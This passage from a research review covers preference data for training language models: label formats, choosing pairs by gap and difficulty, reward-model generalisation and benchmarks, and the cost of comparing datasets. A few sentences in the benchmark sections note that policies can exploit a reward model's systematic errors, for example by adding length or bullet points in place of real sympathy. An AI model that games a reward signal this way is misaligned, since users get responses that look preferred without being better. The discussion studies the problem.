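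The preferences mostly agreed with the helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in the two responses' ratings. But when both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons can record differences that a five-point scale misses.

For the comparisons, the developers used the Bradley-Terry loss and a variant that multiplies it by the strength of the preference, *m*, from 1 to 3:

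$$L = -m \log \sigma(d)$$

A pair with a "much better" response then counts three times as much as one with a "slightly better" response. All the reward models below started from Llama 3.1 70B.

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ratings of five qualities | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons without strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7 |
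| Helpfulness ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best trained on comparisons alone differed by only 0.3 points, so the form of the label made little difference. Discarding the strength of the comparisons, as many developers do, lowered the score by 1.2 points. With DPO, however, the weighted and ordinary losses scored almost the same on the chat benchmark Arena Hard (52.9 and 52.8).

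The ratings and comparisons aren't perfectly matched. The developers dropped near-ties from the comparisons, whereas a model can learn from two responses with equal ratings. Annotators also rated both responses before comparing them, which may have made the two kinds of labels more alike.

Annotators' written reasons didn't help. Reward models that learned to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for those that learned only to name the winner. This fits the small effect of explanations in *AIR*.

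### How large should the gap be?

*AIR* favours moderate gaps, but the newer *ActiveUltraFeedback* favours large ones. In that experiment, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) changed only the rule for choosing two responses per prompt, keeping UltraFeedback's prompts, a pool of 30 models and an AI judge fixed. They then trained both a reward model and a DPO model from Tülu 3 8B. The table shows gains in percentage points for eight of their nine rules.

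| Responses in each pair | DPO, four benchmarks | Reward model, *RewardBench 2* |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| Best of four and a random other one | +3.6 | +28.7 |
| Two whose ranking is most uncertain | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two that are probably both very good | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| Large and small Qwen 3 models | +13.7 | +10.0 |
| Probable best and probable worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
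| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |

The researchers devised the last two rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, which use a set of small reward models to predict each response's score and how uncertain that prediction is. DRTS draws random scores from the plausible range and pairs the highest with the lowest, while DeltaUCB picks the pair that could have the largest score gap. The judge then labels only two responses per prompt, and the predictions improve as labels come in.

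All four large-gap rules were far ahead with DPO. Much of their lead came from the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, but without it DRTS would still gain 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random pairs. Pairing two very good responses worked badly, so a good chosen response isn't enough.

How well a rule for choosing the preferred response works can depend heavily on what the data is used for. The Qwen rule, which always treats the larger model's response as chosen and needs no judge, was the best rule for DPO and easily the worst for reward models. Melikidze and colleagues blame a lack of variety. A more specific possibility is that the reward model took the shortcut described in *AIR* and learned to recognize the larger Qwen model's style, because that model always wins.

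Reward models also needed more data than DPO. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, DPO did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than with 60,000 random pairs, while reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original UltraFeedback. These methods reduce only the number of labels needed, because 30 models still have to answer every prompt.

Large gaps may have done badly in *AIR* because some of the large-gap pairs had mediocre chosen responses. *AIR* doesn't describe a control for the chosen response's score in its test of gaps. Pairing the best response with the worst, by contrast, widens the gap and also guarantees a good chosen response. This explanation fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the chosen response matters much more than the rejected one. They conclude that a larger gap helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen response.

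*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found that DPO can succeed even with weak chosen responses. This doesn't necessarily contradict the point above, because a model can improve on its starting point with weak chosen responses and still improve more with strong ones.

Two other studies favour large gaps. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), DPO on 5,000 pairs with large gaps beat DPO on 5,000 pairs with small ones, though the study argues for training differently on small-gap pairs instead of discarding them. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, a Llama 3 model trained on large-gap pairs had a win rate about three points higher than one trained on pairs built the usual way.

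Some developers now require the preferred response to be both good and clearly better than the rejected one. For the helpfulness data in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, a judge scored four on-policy responses from 1 to 10, and the developers paired the best with the worst. They kept the pair only if the best scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst.

### Easy pairs or hard ones?

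Researchers can also select pairs by how hard a model finds them, but two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend removing the hardest pairs. To find these, they split a dataset in half, trained DPO models on one half and measured the loss on each pair in the other, treating pairs with a high loss as hard. On UltraFeedback and a 7,000-pair mixture, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better when trained on only the easiest 50–60% of the data than on all of it. The full method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16% over ordinary DPO.

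In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin instead kept the hardest 10% of pairs. They took a Llama 3 model already trained with DPO and calculated its DPO score for each response, based on how much more likely that training had made the model to write it. The hardest pairs were those with the smallest difference when the rejected response's score was subtracted from the chosen one's. The table shows scores for a small reward model on RewardBench and length-adjusted win rates for Tülu 3 8B after DPO.

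| Dataset | Reward model: hardest tenth | Random tenth | All pairs | DPO: hardest tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

Reward models trained on the hardest tenth of the pairs beat those trained on a random tenth every time, but models trained on all the pairs had a higher total score than either on three of the four datasets. Qi and colleagues report that the hardest tenth beat the full dataset about two thirds of the time, but in their published reward-model scores it did so in 11 of 20 cases, including the totals. Training on only the hardest tenth could sharply lower the score in a single subject, as on Skywork, where the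 reasoning score fell from 83.5 to 61.4.

The smallest differences in their ranking are negative, which means the Llama model favours the rejected response. If it disagreed with UltraFeedback's labels as often as the reward model FsfairX did, in about a quarter of pairs, every pair in the selected tenth would be disputed. Yet *When Data is the Algorithm* improved DPO by removing disputed pairs. Since reward models trained on the hardest tenth performed well, many of those labels were probably right. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, performance still dropped, which also suggests that wrong labels weren't the main problem.

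In Qi and colleagues' own tests, their method also scored higher than a version of Gao and colleagues' method on all four datasets, for both reward models and DPO. But they let each method keep only a tenth of the data, while Gao and colleagues had kept at least half. Gao and colleagues' method may have scored lower because the easiest tenth of the data is too easy.

The right level of difficulty also depends on the model. Gao and colleagues got the best results with the easiest 64% of a dataset for a 3-billion-parameter model and the easiest 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. A developer therefore can't publish one selection from a dataset that is ideal for every model.

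### Choosing pairs before anyone labels them

Most of these selection methods start with labelled pairs, so they save training time but not the cost of labels. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, ask which comparisons are worth paying for. Eight responses to one prompt make 28 possible pairs, and generating the responses is cheap compared with paying people to judge every pair.

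They prove that, with enough labels and under certain assumptions, the shortfall of a DPO model from the best possible policy is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of labels. The matrix Σ_D describes how much can be learned about the model's parameters from the selected comparisons (the dagger marks a kind of inverse), and *I* describes how strongly changes in those parameters affect the model's responses. The expression is large when the comparisons provide little information about parameters that strongly affect the responses. Developers can estimate it from the starting model and choose pairs that make it small.

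In one test, GPT-2 Large learned to write positive film reviews from only 175 comparisons, and choosing them this way gave better results than taking arbitrary ones. In another, Han and colleagues selected 50% or 60% of HH-RLHF's pairs for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 then compared the model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses, and the model won more often than one trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size. These are small, old models, and the language-model tests didn't include a large-gap rule such as DRTS.

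*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build such data, describes the two main approaches, selecting pairs with a clear winner and selecting pairs with an uncertain one, but doesn't rank them. Song agrees with the experiments that even a good judge can't help if the responses lack informative contrasts, and also argues that the judge's reliability limits the result. *AIR* complicates the latter claim, because labels from Llama 3.1 70B produced a chatbot 1.4 points better than labels from a Skywork reward model did, even though the Skywork model had scored ten points higher on RewardBench. Either the more accurate judge gave less useful labels, or RewardBench didn't measure the kind of accuracy that mattered here.

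### Mostly one model and AI labels

He and colleagues, Melikidze and colleagues, and Qi and colleagues (for DPO) all started from Tülu 3 8B. Any agreement between their results may be due to something particular to that model. *AIR* repeated its main tests with another annotator and other prompts, but not with another starting model.

Most of the labels studied also come from AI. In *AIR* and *ActiveUltraFeedback*, language models supplied the labels and judged some of the final tests. If the labeling and judging models both rate a certain style highly, pairs in that style will look more useful than people would find them. An 8 from Llama is also not the same as an 8 from a person, so developers can't apply *AIR*'s thresholds directly to human ratings.

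Combinations of ingredients remain largely untested. A gap of 2 or 3 was best with *AIR*'s pool of 17 models, but a stronger pool or a different mix of on-policy responses could change the best gap. Song considers a unified comparison "inherently difficult" because each result is tied to particular models, datasets and tests. Testing just three settings for each of five ingredients in every combination would take 243 runs for one model, without repeats.

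## Do reward models carry over to other data, and do benchmarks show it?

Reward models carry over only partly to other data. One trained on HelpSteer3-Preference picked the better response in 79% of that dataset's own test pairs, but in only 61% of pairs from the helpful part of HH-RLHF. Benchmarks show some of this weakness. A high benchmark score is a fairly good sign that a reward model can pick the best of several responses, but a weaker sign that training with it can produce a good chatbot.

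### Accuracy at home and away

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others. Three of their six datasets are about helpfulness: the helpful part of HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3-Preference and UltraFeedback. The other three are about harmlessness: the harmless part of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, a small set whose labels combine several criteria for responsible AI. They tested each reward model only on datasets in the same category as its training data.

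The study is mainly about training a large model on labels from a smaller one, but it also includes reference models trained on the datasets' own labels. The reference models' results are more useful for comparing datasets. The table shows the accuracy of those based on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three runs.

| Trained on | Tested on HH-RLHF (helpful) | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on UltraFeedback |
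|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful) | 72.6% | 67.8% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 73.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 64.7% | 71.3% | 77.3% |

The drop from 79% to 61% exaggerates the loss, because the two tests aren't equally hard. Even the reward model trained on HH-RLHF got only 73% on the HH-RLHF test, probably because many of the dataset's labels are noisy. Comparing the two models on that same test is fairer. HelpSteer3's reward model scored 11.7 points lower than HH-RLHF's and beat chance by about half as much.

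Across all six datasets and two base models, reward models trained on a different dataset were 5.2 points less accurate on average. Most of this gap comes from helpfulness, where the average gap calculated from the published accuracies is 8.4 points, compared with 2.0 for harmlessness.

| Trained on | Tested on HH-RLHF (harmless) | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmless) | 72.5% | 92.6% | 90.2% |
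| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9% | 89.3% | 81.2% |
| RAIL | 70.2% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF came last on that dataset's own test. The one trained on RAIL scored seven points higher, although RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs. The order was the same with Qwen3 8B, so the result is unlikely to be specific to Llama, but the reason for it is unclear.

Le and colleagues also propose a training method, ANCHOR, which penalizes a reward model if its internal representations move too far from those of the original language model. Reward models trained this way on a smaller model's labels carried over to other datasets almost as well as the reference models, with an average difference of 0.2 points. They still scored about 5.5 points below reference models trained on the target dataset, so ANCHOR mostly made up for the weak labels but did not close the gap between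 datasets.

The gap also affects which responses a reward model selects. The ANCHOR model trained on UltraFeedback picked the best of four UltraFeedback responses 55% of the time, compared with 49% for the model trained on HelpSteer3 and 45% for the one trained on HH-RLHF.

### Several changes at once

A preference shift is a difference in prompts, responses or labelling rules between a reward model's training data and the data it meets later. Le and colleagues call the shift between their datasets "compound" because all three change together. They measured some of the differences:

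| Dataset | Average prompt (tokens) | Average chosen response (tokens) | Longer response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (helpful) | 162 | 56 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | 565 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | 182 | 275 | 56% |
| HH-RLHF (harmless) | 149 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 61 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | 137 | 47 | 34% |

A chosen response in HelpSteer3 is about seven times as long as one in the helpful part of HH-RLHF. The three helpfulness datasets also got their labels in different ways. When the reward model trained on HelpSteer3 does badly on HH-RLHF, the cause could be the short answers, the unfamiliar prompts, the annotators' different preferences, or a combination.

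The table counts against a simple explanation based on length. The longer response wins slightly more than half the time in all three helpfulness datasets, so a reward model that only learned to favour length would do about equally well on each. It would do worse on the harmlessness datasets, where the shorter response usually wins.

### When users want different things

In *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), the right answer changes with the user's request. In one item, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of "armed robbery", and another asks for an explanation of the term for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A terse, formal answer suits the first prompt but not the second.

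The benchmark has 1,097 such items. Language models wrote four answers for each item, which differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a prompt to suit each answer and two paraphrases of every prompt. Since Zhou and Li checked the maths and code answers for correctness, a reward model can't succeed on those items just by spotting a mistake.

They tested 24 reward-model set-ups. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Reward-V2 model was the best at comparing pairs, choosing the right answer 70% of the time. Choosing among all four answers was harder. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model asked to rank the answers, had the top score of 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Skywork's model scored 49.2% and was far more consistent. It ranked the four answers identically for all three versions of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with 16% for Qwen3-235B.

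Language models wrote all the answers and tailored prompts, so real users might disagree about which answer fits. Zhou and Li checked a fifth of the items by hand. They didn't train chatbots with the reward models, and their results can't be used to rank datasets because the reward models differ in much more than their training data.

### From held-out pairs to *RewardBench 2*

Developers used to test reward models mainly on held-out pairs from older datasets. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that annotator disagreement limited accuracy on datasets such as HH-RLHF to about 60–70%, and that newer datasets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar had no test sets.

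Many pairs in RewardBench have a checkable reason for preferring one response, such as a bug or a factual error in the other. The benchmark also includes four older test sets as an extra category, with half the weight of the others. The best reward model at the time, ArmoRM, scored 89.0 overall and 74.3 on the older sets. Another reward model scored 79.3 overall but 75.3 on the older sets, so the old and new tests ranked the two models differently.

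RewardBench is now so easy that it no longer separates the best models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores as high as 95.1 and also reports results on two harder benchmarks. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models notice subtle errors and ignore style, and JudgeBench tests objective judgement on difficult tasks. The table combines that paper's figures with the *RewardBench 2* scores from Malik and colleagues.

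| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 73.8 | 70.2 | 76.5 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 71.1 | 64.2 | 72.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 70.0 | 66.5 | 75.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 81.6 | 69.3 | 75.5 |

The five models are within two points of one another on RewardBench but almost 13 points apart on RM-Bench. The model in fourth place on RewardBench is the best of the five on the other three benchmarks.

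*RewardBench 2* takes about 70% of its prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. Many earlier benchmarks reused prompts from public chatbot tests, which can make a benchmark look better at predicting results on those tests. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks also matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained themselves. They suspect that some developers had tuned their models to the first benchmark.

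### Does a higher score mean a better chatbot?

Researchers have compared benchmark scores with results from two uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates several responses and the reward model picks one. The other use is training a policy, either through PPO or by choosing pairs for DPO.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* tested nine popular reward models in September 2024. Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response that a reward model scored highest became the chosen response, and a randomly ranked one became the rejected response. The researchers used DPO to train a separate chatbot on each reward model's pairs, then collected 12,190 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena.

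The best of the nine chatbots had an Arena rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the untuned model. Four rated slightly below the untuned model, though within the margin of error. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower Arena ratings for the resulting chatbots. For instance, InternLM2-20B scores 90.2 on RewardBench and produced a chatbot rated 1173, while OffsetBias scores 89.0 and produced one rated 1200.

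The researchers' own benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), did much better, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). But with only nine models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. PPE also had an advantage because its preference labels come from Chatbot Arena, the same site whose visitors' preferences it was used to predict.

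Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran a more controlled experiment without human judges. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the "gold" judge of quality, and the other nine served as imperfect substitutes. For each combination, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

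$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

*J* is the average score from the gold judge, π₀ is the starting model, π is the policy trained with the substitute, and π* is the policy trained with the gold judge. A value of 1 means the substitute was as useful as the gold judge, and 0 means it brought no improvement.

| Benchmark | Reward models | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (human preferences) | 9 | Arena rating after DPO | 0.77 |
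| RewardBench data | 10 | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| RewardBench data | 10 | PPO | 0.64 |
| RewardBench 2 | 113 | Best-of-N | 0.87 |

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a reward model's accuracy predicted PPO results less well than best-of-N results, especially in maths, where its rank correlation was 0.61 with best-of-N results but only 0.15 with PPO results. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies. Calibration error predicted almost nothing about the results of either method, which is another reason not to rank datasets by it.

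The correlations in the table aren't directly comparable. The 113 reward models range from weak to strong, and it is easier to predict that a strong model will beat a weak one than to rank nine good ones.

### Why accuracy can mislead

Wen and colleagues start from a simple case in which a reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus independent random noise. If both follow a bell curve, the model's accuracy *a* determines what share *s* of a rise in its score is real improvement. Their equations simplify to

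$$s = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

About 10% of the rise is real at 60% accuracy, half at 75%, and about 90% at 90%. If actual reward models worked like this, two with the same accuracy would be equally useful.

In the experiments, quality hardly fell with one gold judge as the substitute reward models' scores were pushed higher, but with another it declined for nearly all the substitutes, including some of similar accuracy. The decline is probably because reward models make systematic mistakes, such as favoring long answers, that a policy can learn to exploit.

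Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no damage during training and that some even help. Its alternative measure, which accounts for how harmful each mistake is, usually predicted the quality of tuned models better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models with nearly equal benchmark scores can have very different effects in training. It compares Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before naming the better response. They scored within 0.6 points of each other on HelpSteer3, on PPE and on a two-response version of *RewardBench 2*. Each was then used to train Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on other tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept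 improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

They attribute this to reward models making correct choices for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A policy trained on such a model's rewards could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

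This explanation is plausible, but Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same family as the policy, which may have helped it.

### A good reward model for a different policy

Malik and colleagues found direct evidence that such a match matters. They compared *RewardBench 2* scores with results from both uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, they used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses per question on seven tests, and this comparison gave the correlation of 0.87. For PPO, they used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B, starting from the version before preference tuning.

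Reward models with low *RewardBench 2* scores tended to do badly when used with PPO. But between 49.8 and 68.5, a higher score brought little benefit, as long as the reward model suited the policy.

Some high-scoring reward models did much worse because they didn't match the policy. This happened in two ways:

- The reward model started from a different model. Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the same base model, but reward models built on the Instruct version often didn't help Tülu improve.
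- The reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. One trained only on Skywork's data did badly when the policy practised on prompts from the Tülu 3 mixture.

The first mismatch had the larger effect, and it persisted when the researchers changed how heavily PPO penalized drift from the starting model. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a top reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

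The second mismatch, a preference shift, matters when choosing a dataset. In Ivison and colleagues' PPO comparison, each dataset's reward model and policy used the same source of prompts, so each dataset benefited from familiar prompts. A developer with different prompts might get a different ranking of the datasets.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that adapt to individual users, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks do. This fits the idea that a benchmark is more useful when it resembles the intended application.

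### Which dataset comes first?

A dataset's rank can depend on the test. In Le and colleagues' results for Llama, HelpSteer3 ranks first of the three helpfulness datasets on its own test and last on the HH-RLHF test. Each of the three ranks first on its own test, so a developer could make any of them look best by choosing the test.

A fairer way to compare two datasets is to test on a third. With both Llama and Qwen, reward models trained on UltraFeedback score higher than those trained on HH-RLHF on the HelpSteer3 test, and higher than those trained on HelpSteer3 on the HH-RLHF test. This supports UltraFeedback's reputation as a broadly useful dataset. The order of HelpSteer3 and HH-RLHF on the UltraFeedback test depends on the base model. HelpSteer3 leads by two points with Llama, while HH-RLHF leads by more than three with Qwen.

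Combined benchmarks have the same problem. Shen and colleagues found that different datasets did best on different parts of RewardBench. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two preference mixtures and found that Skywork's was better for safety and for recognizing on-topic answers, while Tülu 3's was better for factual accuracy. Training on both mixtures gave the highest average score with every base model. The ranking of the two mixtures therefore depends on how much weight a benchmark gives to each of these categories.

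Filtering a single dataset differently can also change how reward models rank. Lambert and colleagues tested two versions of the chatbot Zephyr as reward models, which they say differed only in how the developers had filtered UltraFeedback. One scored 91.6 on chat and 74.3 on safety, and the other scored 95.3 and 61.0.

### Whose labels does the benchmark use?

A benchmark labelled by one model may favour datasets labelled by the same model, just as GPT-4, when acting as the judge, may favour chatbots trained on its labels. UltraFeedback's test set has this problem because GPT-4 labelled both the test set and the training data.

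The first RewardBench has a related weakness in its easiest chat pairs, where the chosen response comes from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. People checked the pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo's answers are probably better, but a reward model could get many of the pairs right by recognizing the style. *RewardBench 2* also relies on AI judgement for factual questions. Two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand.

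*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* avoided AI judges for this reason and instead used human votes and, separately, answers that a program can check. Human votes can also favour particular datasets. A reward model trained on Arena votes is likely to do well on PPE's human-preference test, even where Arena visitors' tastes are a poor guide to safety.

The results in *R-Align* suggest how much an AI judge could affect scores. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also judged whether each model's reasons matched them. On HelpSteer3, Gemini chose the right response 78.1% of the time, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning at 79.9%. When the reasons also had to match, Gemini led by 73.7% to 69.9%. Gemini may have given better reasons, but it would also be expected to agree with itself. Reward models trained on Gemini's explanations, including Lai and colleagues' own,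 could have the same advantage, although theirs also produced better chatbots.

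## Why are side-by-side comparisons rare, and what would a fair one tell us?

Comparisons are rare partly because they take many training runs, but computing costs are not the main obstacle, at least for DPO. Poor records, data shared between datasets and disagreement about what makes a dataset good are harder to overcome. A fair comparison could help a reward model developer decide whether to buy new labels, how many to buy and which existing datasets to combine. It couldn't show that one dataset is best for every purpose.

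### Two claims to be first

In June 2024, Ivison and colleagues tuned chatbots on 14 preference datasets and trained separate reward models on five of them. Nvidia tested reward models trained on four datasets the same month. Shen and colleagues were wrong to write in September 2024 that there were "no existing efforts" to compare preference datasets, though later in their paper they write more cautiously that there had been "little comparison".

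Shen and colleagues' claim holds in a narrower sense. They wanted measurements that describe the data itself, work for any set of preference pairs and don't depend on one base model, whereas earlier comparisons ranked datasets by the performance of models trained on them.

*When Data is the Algorithm*, from November 2025, offers the "first systematic cross-analysis" of five open DPO datasets. In an appendix, it acknowledges the 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues but objects that they treated each dataset as a single block. The newer study does differ, since it examined every pair and used eight models instead of one. But it also says that earlier analyses covered only small subsets of the available datasets, which is odd because the 2024 comparison included nearly three times as many datasets as the newer one.

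### Few datasets in common

The table shows which datasets the main studies covered. In one of these studies, Movva and colleagues compared the preferences in the data rather than the performance of tuned chatbots.

| Dataset | Ivison and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Movva and colleagues | *When Data is the Algorithm* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| HH-RLHF | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
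| Chatbot Arena | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tülu 3 mixture | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| HelpSteer | First version | No | No | HelpSteer2 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | SHP-2 | No | Reddit votes | No |
| In one study only | AlpacaFarm, Capybara, Nectar, Orca pairs, PRM800k, StackExchange | None | Community Alignment, PRISM | ORPO, Code-Preference-Pairs |

If different versions of a dataset are counted as one, the four studies cover 17 datasets. Ten appear in only one study, and none appears in all four. The three studies that came after June 2024 have no dataset in common, so their results can hardly be used to check one another. An exception is Chatbot Arena's effect on safety, which two of the four studies found using quite different methods.

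Mixtures such as Tülu 3 and ORPO also reuse pairs from other datasets in the table, so two studies can test some of the same pairs under different names.

### How much would it cost?

*When Data is the Algorithm* attributes the shortage of comparisons largely to computing costs and a lack of detailed quality labels. Its main experiment required 40 training runs to train eight models on each of five datasets. Training the same models on three versions of UltraMix added 24 runs, and training two models on filtered versions of the five datasets added 10.

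A comparison that also tested the effect of size and chance would need more. Ten datasets, three models, three dataset sizes and three repeats make

$$10 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 270$$

runs. That sounds prohibitive, but DPO runs are cheap. The published figure for tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the Tülu 3 mixture is 11 GPU hours. It probably means 11 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, or 88 GPU hours. A single A100, the type of GPU used, would have had to run at about 84% of its theoretical top speed to finish in 11 hours, which is far better than training usually achieves.

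Training time rises roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. If a third of the 270 runs used 5,000 pairs, a third 10,000 and a third 40,000, they would process about 5 million pairs in total. That is 18 times the size of the Tülu 3 mixture, so all 270 runs would take about 1,600 GPU hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, they would cost $3,200. Human labels for one dataset of 40,000 pairs would cost at least $40,000 at Lambert's prices.

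This estimate leaves out some large costs. Testing every model on 14 benchmarks would produce 3,780 scores, and some benchmarks require a paid AI judge. Trying five training settings for each combination of dataset and model would add 150 runs. PPO is also much more expensive than DPO because the policy has to write new responses throughout training. Ivison and colleagues cut down their larger datasets for the PPO comparison because they lacked the computing power to use all the data. Cost is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of PPO comparisons, but a weak one for the shortage of DPO comparisons.

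A well-equipped laboratory clearly has the resources to compare datasets on a large scale. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, has compared more than 120 datasets in over 600 training runs. But those datasets are for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from good example answers, not for preference training.

### Missing records and shared sources

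Anyone comparing datasets needs to know where the examples came from. *When Data is the Algorithm* points out that the Tülu 3 mixture includes examples from several earlier mixtures without recording the details of each one. Many other datasets contain only a chosen and a rejected response, so nobody can tell whether the choice was close.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, tried to reconstruct such histories automatically. They started with 83 popular text datasets for tuning language models. For each one, AI agents read its page on Hugging Face, followed links to papers, code and blog posts, and listed the datasets it drew on. The agents then did the same for each of those sources, while people checked the doubtful links. This produced a family tree of 430 datasets with 971 connections.

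The tree revealed duplication that the datasets' developers had probably not noticed. In 17 of the 83 datasets, more than 1% of the examples were exact repeats. Open-instruct-v1 had the most, at 46%, because it included both a dataset and a larger collection that already contained it. These figures cover all kinds of tuning data, so the rate for preference datasets could differ.

Shared sources cause a second problem when they contain test questions. Li and colleagues found benchmark questions in 19 of the 83 datasets. One of these datasets, Caco-1.3M, contained 38% of the questions in the maths benchmark Omni-Math. Its developers had inherited them from other datasets. A comparison that used Omni-Math as a test would favour Caco-1.3M, because a model trained on it would already have seen those questions.

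Original data may also be getting scarcer. In the tree, the number of new general-purpose datasets without a known source fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025. But the starting list favours popular datasets, so recent originals may be missing because few people had used them yet.

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), a study of training objectives, shows one way to deal with overlap. The researchers set aside 24,806 preference pairs for a final test, then removed every pair whose prompt also appeared in their training data or earlier tests. This left 22,561 pairs, or 9% fewer. Their matching ignored capitalization and spacing but would have missed a reworded prompt.

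Two versions of UltraFeedback supplied 89% of the original 24,806 pairs, so an unadjusted average over the four datasets would have mostly reflected UltraFeedback. In some checks, the researchers therefore treated both versions as one family and gave each family equal weight.

### No common yardstick

Shen and colleagues admit that little is known about what "better" can mean for a preference dataset. This is a practical problem because reasonable tests can give opposite results for the same data.

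The two 70-billion-parameter reward models from Ivison and colleagues are an example. The policy trained with the UltraFeedback reward model solved 58.0% of school maths problems, compared with 51.5% for the policy trained with the mixture's reward model. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the mixture's policy had the higher win rate, 31.6% against 26.7%. The developer of a maths tutor could therefore choose UltraFeedback, while the developer of a general chatbot could choose the mixture.

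Researchers also can't compare public datasets with the ones that large companies use. Chalkidis found that even when companies describe how their annotators compare responses, they say little about how they select prompts or filter the finished data. A public ranking could therefore identify the best open dataset without showing whether it meets the companies' standards.

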